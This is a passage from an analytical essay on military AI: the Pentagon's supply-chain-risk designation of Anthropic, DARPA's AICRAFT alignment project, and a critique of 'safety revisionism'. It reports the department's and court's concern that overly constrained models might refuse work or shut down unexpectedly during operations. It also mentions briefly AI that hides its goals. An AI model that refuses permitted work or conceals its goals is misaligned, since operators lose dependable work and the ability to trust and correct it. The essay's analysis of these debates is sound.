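The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If so, the argument was more about who should decide than about whether Claude was ready.

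In March the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It did so because the company refused to authorise the two uses, according to an April appeals court order published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). An internal department memorandum also raised the concern that Anthropic might disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The company replied that it had no remote "kill switch".

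Two courts reached different conclusions under different laws. In August, a judge in California called one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The dissenting judge argued that the law was not meant for a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic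 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

For Amodei, a reliable model doesn't make deadly mistakes, while the department's memorandum focused more on the risk that a model might refuse to work. Safety research can help prevent either problem, and a military customer can choose which to address. For example, it may accept a filter that keeps a missile intact but reject one that stops an attack its commanders want.

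The dispute is evidence of what one supplier and one customer wanted from safety work. It doesn't show whether learned missile guidance is reliable, because Claude is a large language model, not a flight controller.

### AICRAFT and the argument about abstaining

A few weeks after Amodei's refusal, a smaller project raised the question of whether safety researchers should work for the military at all. AICRAFT, funded by DARPA and run by the company AE Studio, invited researchers in AI alignment, the work of trying to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. AE Studio planned to choose six researchers and give each a team of engineers for two weeks to test a risky idea. Each researcher would spend about four hours on the project and receive $1,000. The most promising idea might get another three months.

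AE Studio argued that armed forces can't deploy an AI system that hides its goals or behaves unpredictably in new conditions. Because they need reliable systems, armed forces could therefore fund alignment research on a scale that charities and ordinary grants can't match.

One critic, an opponent of war, compared the project to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. The critic argued that armed forces are among the worst possible users of AI because they want systems that are dangerous by design. An AI that faithfully obeys a military is aligned with its users, but that does not protect the people it attacks. The critic also cited American military action in Iran and Venezuela, which they considered violations of international law.

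Supporters replied that AICRAFT paid for basic research, as National Science Foundation grants do. They also argued that the Pentagon would build AI systems with or without alignment researchers, and that those systems would be less safe if the researchers stayed away.

The first reply explains why the research is funded, not how people will use the results. The Air Force paid for basic RL research in the 1970s, and by the 1990s one of its laboratories was applying RL to a missile problem. The benefits of basic research may justify the risk of military use, but funding it as basic research doesn't remove that risk.

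The second reply is stronger, but it is hard to reconcile with AE Studio's own case for the project. If the military can't deploy unreliable AI, staying away would delay deployment. If it will deploy unreliable AI anyway, staying away would make the deployed systems less safe, but its need for reliability is a weaker reason to expect generous funding. Both claims could be partly true, for example if commanders accept unreliable AI for analysing documents but not for choosing targets. The effect of joining would then depend on which system the research improves.

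A researcher who declines to build a standard safety filter may only pass the work to someone else, because many engineers can build one. AE Studio said that alignment specialists are much scarcer than general machine-learning engineers. If so, a specialist's refusal would matter more, whether it delayed dangerous weapons or left existing ones less safe.

The Anthropic dispute is weak evidence against AE Studio's optimism. The Pentagon is supposed to insist on reliability, yet by Amodei's account it hadn't accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on this. But this was one refusal during a bitter contract dispute, and DARPA was willing to fund AICRAFT at about the same time.

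### Has the language of safety lowered standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have changed the meaning of safety terms, which lets armed forces adopt systems that older engineering standards would reject. They call this "safety revisionism". Their complaint is nearly the opposite of the worry that safety research makes weapons too dependable.

In traditional engineering, society first decides how much risk to accept, and engineers must then show that a system stays below that level. Khlaaf and Myers West take their model from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target a thousand times lower. He believed that in a democracy, technologists should measure the risks, and the public and its representatives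 should decide which are acceptable.

A "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now use the term for claims such as a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or specifying a use. Similarly, "red-teaming" once meant staging a realistic attack to test whether an organisation could detect and resist it, but in AI it often means asking a model questions until it produces something harmful.

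Khlaaf and Myers West see the consequences at the Pentagon, where a task force that was supposed to work out how to evaluate large AI models ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation. They say there is little public detail about how that unit will test its systems.

Their evidence is good on how the words have changed, but less convincing on whether that change lowered the standards. The Pentagon had other reasons to move quickly, including fear of China, which they discuss at length. Their criticism is also about large general-purpose models and applies only partly to safe RL, where researchers usually state a limit and count how often the system breaks it.

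A numerical limit can still be too lax, however. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a standard scale with four levels of safety. A safety function may fail in 1 to 10 per cent of the cases where someone needs it at the lowest level, and in no more than 0.01 per cent at the highest. CONCORD's limit of 5 per cent of missions would fall in the lowest band. Supporting a claim of 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, by the same calculation as for the 59 clean flights. Gaudet's 5,000 runs could support the second-highest level at best, and only for the simulator.

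Safety research in this older sense can slow a weapon's development. Hamilton and colleagues found that some policies became dependent on their safety filters, which gave reviewers a specific fault to look for and a reason to withhold approval until engineers had fixed it.
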